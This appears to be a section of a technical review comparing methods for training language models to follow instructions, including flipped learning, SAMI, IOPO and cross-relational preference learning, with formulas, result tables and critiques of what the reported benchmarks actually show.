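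Both models were trained on the answers "yes" and "no" but not "maybe". The ordinary model has to generate the answer, and its predictions were heavily biased towards "yes" and "no". The flipped model only receives the answer as input, so it can use what it learned about "maybe" in pretraining without having been trained to generate it.

To test this explanation, Ye's group kept the tasks the same and tried 20 pairs of answer words with the same meanings, such as "agree" and "disagree" for "yes" and "no". On RTE, the flipped model's average F1 score, which balances the classes, was 16.4 points higher than the ordinary model's. On PAWS, a paraphrase dataset that both models had trained on, the gap was 34.7 points. The ordinary model did better than the flipped one with its best pair of words, but these were mostly words from its training.

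This is strong evidence that ordinary tuning ties a task to particular answer words and that flipped learning weakens the tie. It doesn't directly show that the model uses the instruction, because the correct class stayed the same whichever words were used to label it. The penalty also compares two answers under the same instruction and doesn't vary the instruction. A direct test would be to give the model trained with flipped learning a different question about the same sentences, as was done with the misleading templates.

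Flipped learning needs a list of possible answers, so it cannot write free text, and it has to score the whole instruction once for each answer. The instruction must also be separable from the input. Meta-tuning on definitions also trained a model to predict part of the instruction, but the model still generated answers in the usual way at test time.

### Two sets of principles and two responses

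Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, train a model to make its responses depend more on the instruction, without showing it any correct responses. The instruction here is a constitution, a short list of principles such as being concise. Their method, SAMI, starts from the assumption that a base model already has a weak link between principles and suitable behaviour, and tries to strengthen it in four steps:

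1. A language model writes principles and their opposites, from which the method draws two constitutions for each query.
2. The model in training writes one response under each constitution.
3. It computes the probability of each response under each constitution, which gives a table with two rows and two columns.
4. Training raises the two matched entries relative to the others in their row and column.

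The table below uses invented probabilities, multiplied by a common factor to make them readable:

| Constitution | y₁, written to be concise | y₂, written to be comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| c₁, "be concise" | **8** | 4 |
| c₂, "be comprehensive" | 2 | **6** |

One contrast keeps the constitution and compares the responses, so it runs along each row. The matched entries make up 8/12 (0.67) of the first row and 6/8 (0.75) of the second. The other contrast keeps the response and compares the constitutions, so it runs down each column. There the shares are 8/10 (0.80) and 6/10 (0.60). For a query x and two constitutions, SAMI increases the average of both contrasts:

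¼ Σⱼ [ log( π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / rowⱼ ) + log( π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / columnⱼ ) ]

Here, π is the model's probability, and rowⱼ and columnⱼ are the averages of the two entries in the matched pair's row and column.

A model that ignored the constitution would have equal entries within each column, so the column shares would be 0.5. The row shares are harder to interpret because the row contrast is derived by assuming that the two responses are equally probable overall, but a long response usually has a much lower probability than a short one under any constitution. The column contrast avoids this problem by keeping the response the same, as TPNLL's ratio does.

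Fränken's group first trained the base model Mistral 7B with principles about being helpful and harmless. After three rounds of training, GPT-4 judged that the trained model's responses fitted the principles better than the original's in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness queries and 77% on harmlessness queries. Against the developers' own instruction-tuned version, the trained model won 54% and 57% of comparisons. With 250 queries of each kind, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the 54% could easily be due to chance.

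The test always required responses to be both helpful and harmless, so these figures do not show that the model had become better at using principles. A model that had only become more cautious might also win. In one example, the original model explained how to pick a lock, while the trained one recommended a locksmith. To tell whether the model was following instructions or had a habit of caution, the test would also need to include instructions for the opposite behaviour.

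A more informative later experiment used Llama 3 70B and 20 principles for summaries, such as writing like a pirate or using emojis. The training constitutions contained either a principle or its opposite. The trained model beat the original 63% of the time on five principles it had not trained on, compared with 60% on the training principles. When it first reasoned about how to apply the principles, the rates were 67% and 68%, respectively. The similar results for new and old principles suggest that training strengthened a general link between principles and responses.

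Mutual information measures how well one can tell from the response which constitution the model received, not how good the response is. A model could raise mutual information by starting every concise summary with one nonsense word and every comprehensive summary with another. Fränken and colleagues warn that too much training can produce "gibberish". They prevented this by keeping the training short. Each round restarted from the original model, so the final version of Mistral 7B received only 6 parameter updates and that of Llama 3 70B only 12. SAMI also favours longer responses unless the principles specify concise ones.

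### Right and wrong pairings

SAMI relies on the model to write a response that fits each constitution. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, instead construct two instructions, x₁ and x₂, that differ in some constraints, and a correct response to each. For example, x₁ might ask for a recipe in at most 100 words and x₂ for the same recipe in at least 300. Swapping the responses gives two wrong pairs, and the loss trains the model to prefer the right pairs:

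L = −log σ( r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) − r(x₁, y₂) − r(x₂, y₁) )

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because r measures change from π_ref, making y₁ equally more probable under both instructions adds the same amount to r for the right pair and the wrong one. These amounts cancel, so the loss falls only if the difference in r between right and wrong pairs grows.

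The table shows the percentage of instructions for which the response met every constraint. The baseline is DPO, which contrasts responses to one instruction at a time. The fourth column shows results for a version of IOPO that compares responses but not instructions. Zhang and colleagues built the TRACE dataset for training and testing, and the TRACE scores here are for instructions with several constraints.

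| Model and test | Before | DPO | Responses only | IOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, TRACE | 54.5 | 67.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, IFEval | 51.6 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE | 52.9 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 74.3 | 71.5 | 77.9 | 78.2 |

The full method does best everywhere, but the version in the fourth column is also trained on both instructions in each pair, with y₁ better under x₁ and y₂ better under x₂. A model that always prefers the same response can't satisfy both comparisons, so this data already requires the model to use the instruction. On IFEval, this version achieves almost all of IOPO's improvement over DPO for Llama and a little more than half for Qwen2. Carefully paired instructions may therefore matter at least as much as the new loss.

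IOPO scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning and DPO even when Zhang's group gave those methods the same number of tokens, so the extra text in IOPO's examples, which each contain four pairings, does not seem to explain all of its advantage. But none of the test results show how often a trained model matches two new instructions with the right responses, which would measure instruction use directly. Better scores on constraints are indirect evidence of instruction use, and this evidence is stronger when the rest of the prompt does not suggest the constraint.

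*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) creates paired instructions by changing the instruction to suit an existing response, so it does not need two new responses. If a response breaks the limit "fewer than 200 words", a language model rewrites the constraint as "at least 200" so that the response satisfies it. The method does this for both responses in a pair, so each is the better one under its own version of the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way averaged 67.1 on SysBench, a test of system prompts in long conversations, compared with 62.5 with DPO. The method also adjusts the loss for how many constraints the two responses handle differently, so reversing the constraints may not explain the whole gain.

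### Constraints that partly overlap

A reversed constraint has no correct responses in common with the original. Many real changes to an instruction are smaller, and some responses stay correct after them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, build training pairs for both kinds of change. Suppose the original instruction asks for at least five bullet points:

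| Changed instruction | Relation to the original | Correct under both | Correct under only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least eight | Narrower | 9 points | 6 points |
| At least two | Wider | 6 points | 3 points |
| Between three and seven | Partial overlap | 6 points | 4 or 9 points |
| At most three | Disjoint | None | 2 or 6 points |

In the third row, a response with nine points is better than one with four under the original instruction and worse under the changed one. A response with six points is correct under both instructions, so the method also uses it as the better response for each. This teaches the model where the requirement ends, as well as that the two instructions differ.

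DeepSeek V3.1, a stronger model, writes the changed instructions and a short program to check each constraint. Li and colleagues keep a program only if it gets at least five of six test cases right. On responses to 108 IFEval prompts, the programs accepted no wrong responses but rejected 15 correct ones. A language model judge accepted four wrong responses and rejected 29 correct ones. The method works only for constraints that a program can check.

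Qwen2.5 7B, trained on pairs made from 433 of IFEval's 541 prompts, improved from 71.2% to 90.7% on the other 108, but those test prompts draw on the same 25 types of constraint as the training prompts. On IFBench, whose constraints were new to the model, its score rose only from 26.5% to 32.0%. AutoIF, an earlier method that generates its own instructions, reached 31.3% on IFBench. Most of the gain on IFEval therefore depends on the constraints being familiar, as it does in reinforcement learning on verifiable constraints.

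Another test comes closer to measuring whether a model uses the instruction, because it changes one constraint and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. The table shows the percentage of instructions for which Qwen2.5 7B met every constraint. Rejection sampling is a simpler method that trains on correct and incorrect responses without changing the instructions.

| Test instructions | Before | Rejection sampling | Cross-relational |
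|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2 | 75.7 | 90.7 |
| Narrower | 53.7 | 57.5 | 68.8 |
| Wider | 58.8 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| Partial overlap | 50.0 | 55.0 | 62.5 |
| Disjoint | 51.2 | 62.5 | 68.8 |

Cross-relational training outscored rejection sampling by 6 to 11 points on every kind of change. A fixed habit could not satisfy both an original constraint and a disjoint one, so these gains are better evidence of instruction use than a higher IFEval score. Counting how often the model satisfied both versions of the same prompt would be stronger evidence, because separate averages can hide cases where the model passed one and failed the other.

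The scores for wider constraints raise a doubt about the test. Any response that meets a constraint also meets a wider one, so widening should make a prompt easier, but the untrained model scored 12 points lower on these prompts than on the originals. The prompts may come from a harder selection, or the constraints may not be wider. For three of the four changes, the paper's appendix prints the same request to DeepSeek, which asks for a narrower constraint. This could be a copying mistake, but it makes it less certain that the rows are labeled correctly.

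### When the answer should stay the same

Contrasts can also train a model not to react to changes in wording. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented CoIN, a method that pairs an instruction and its input with a paraphrase of the instruction and the same input. An additional loss makes the model's internal representations of the two more similar to each other and less similar to those of negative examples. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which experiments with CoIN again, describes one of the negatives as the same instruction with a different input.

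That negative example trains the model to distinguish inputs, not instructions. Yan and colleagues tested CoIN on PromptBench, which changes characters, words or whole sentences in instructions while keeping their meaning, and found that it made models more robust to these changes. But, as with noisy tuning, this robustness could come from ignoring the instruction. A method meant to make models use the instruction would also need a negative example with the same input but an instruction that means something else, and a test in which changing the instruction changes the correct answer.

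*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* tries a variation that applies the loss to the representation at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed only the instruction and input. The original method uses the last token of the answer, by which point the model has also processed the correct response.

### Costs and newer models

Every one of these methods needs something beyond ordinary fine-tuning on existing pairs:

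| Method | Largest model tested | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| MUFFIN | Llama 2 13B | Other models to write most of the data |
| Symbol tuning | Flan-PaLM 540B | Labelled demonstrations with new symbols |
| Flipped learning | T5 11B | A list of possible answers |
| SAMI | Llama 3 70B | A model to write principles, and a limit on training |
| IOPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Paired instructions, and twice DPO's memory |
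| Reversed constraints | Qwen2.5 72B | A model to check and rewrite constraints |
| Cross-relational learning | Qwen2.5 14B | A stronger model and checking programs |

In the IOPO study, training with IOPO took 34.3 hours, compared with 26.3 for DPO and 14.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. None of these three methods slows the finished model, but flipped learning increases the compute needed for each answer.

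The evidence for flipped learning comes only from T5 models, and the evidence for MUFFIN from T5 and Llama 2. Symbol tuning worked on a very large model, but one from 2022. SAMI, IOPO and reversed constraints have results on models from 2023 and 2024. Only the cross-relational study includes a model from 2025, Qwen3-8B, and its results suggest that the gains may be smaller for models that already do well. After training on pairs from IFEval, Qwen3-8B's score on that test went from 89.4% to 89.1%, and its score on IFBench rose from 25.6% to 29.6%, a gain of about 12 prompts out of 294.
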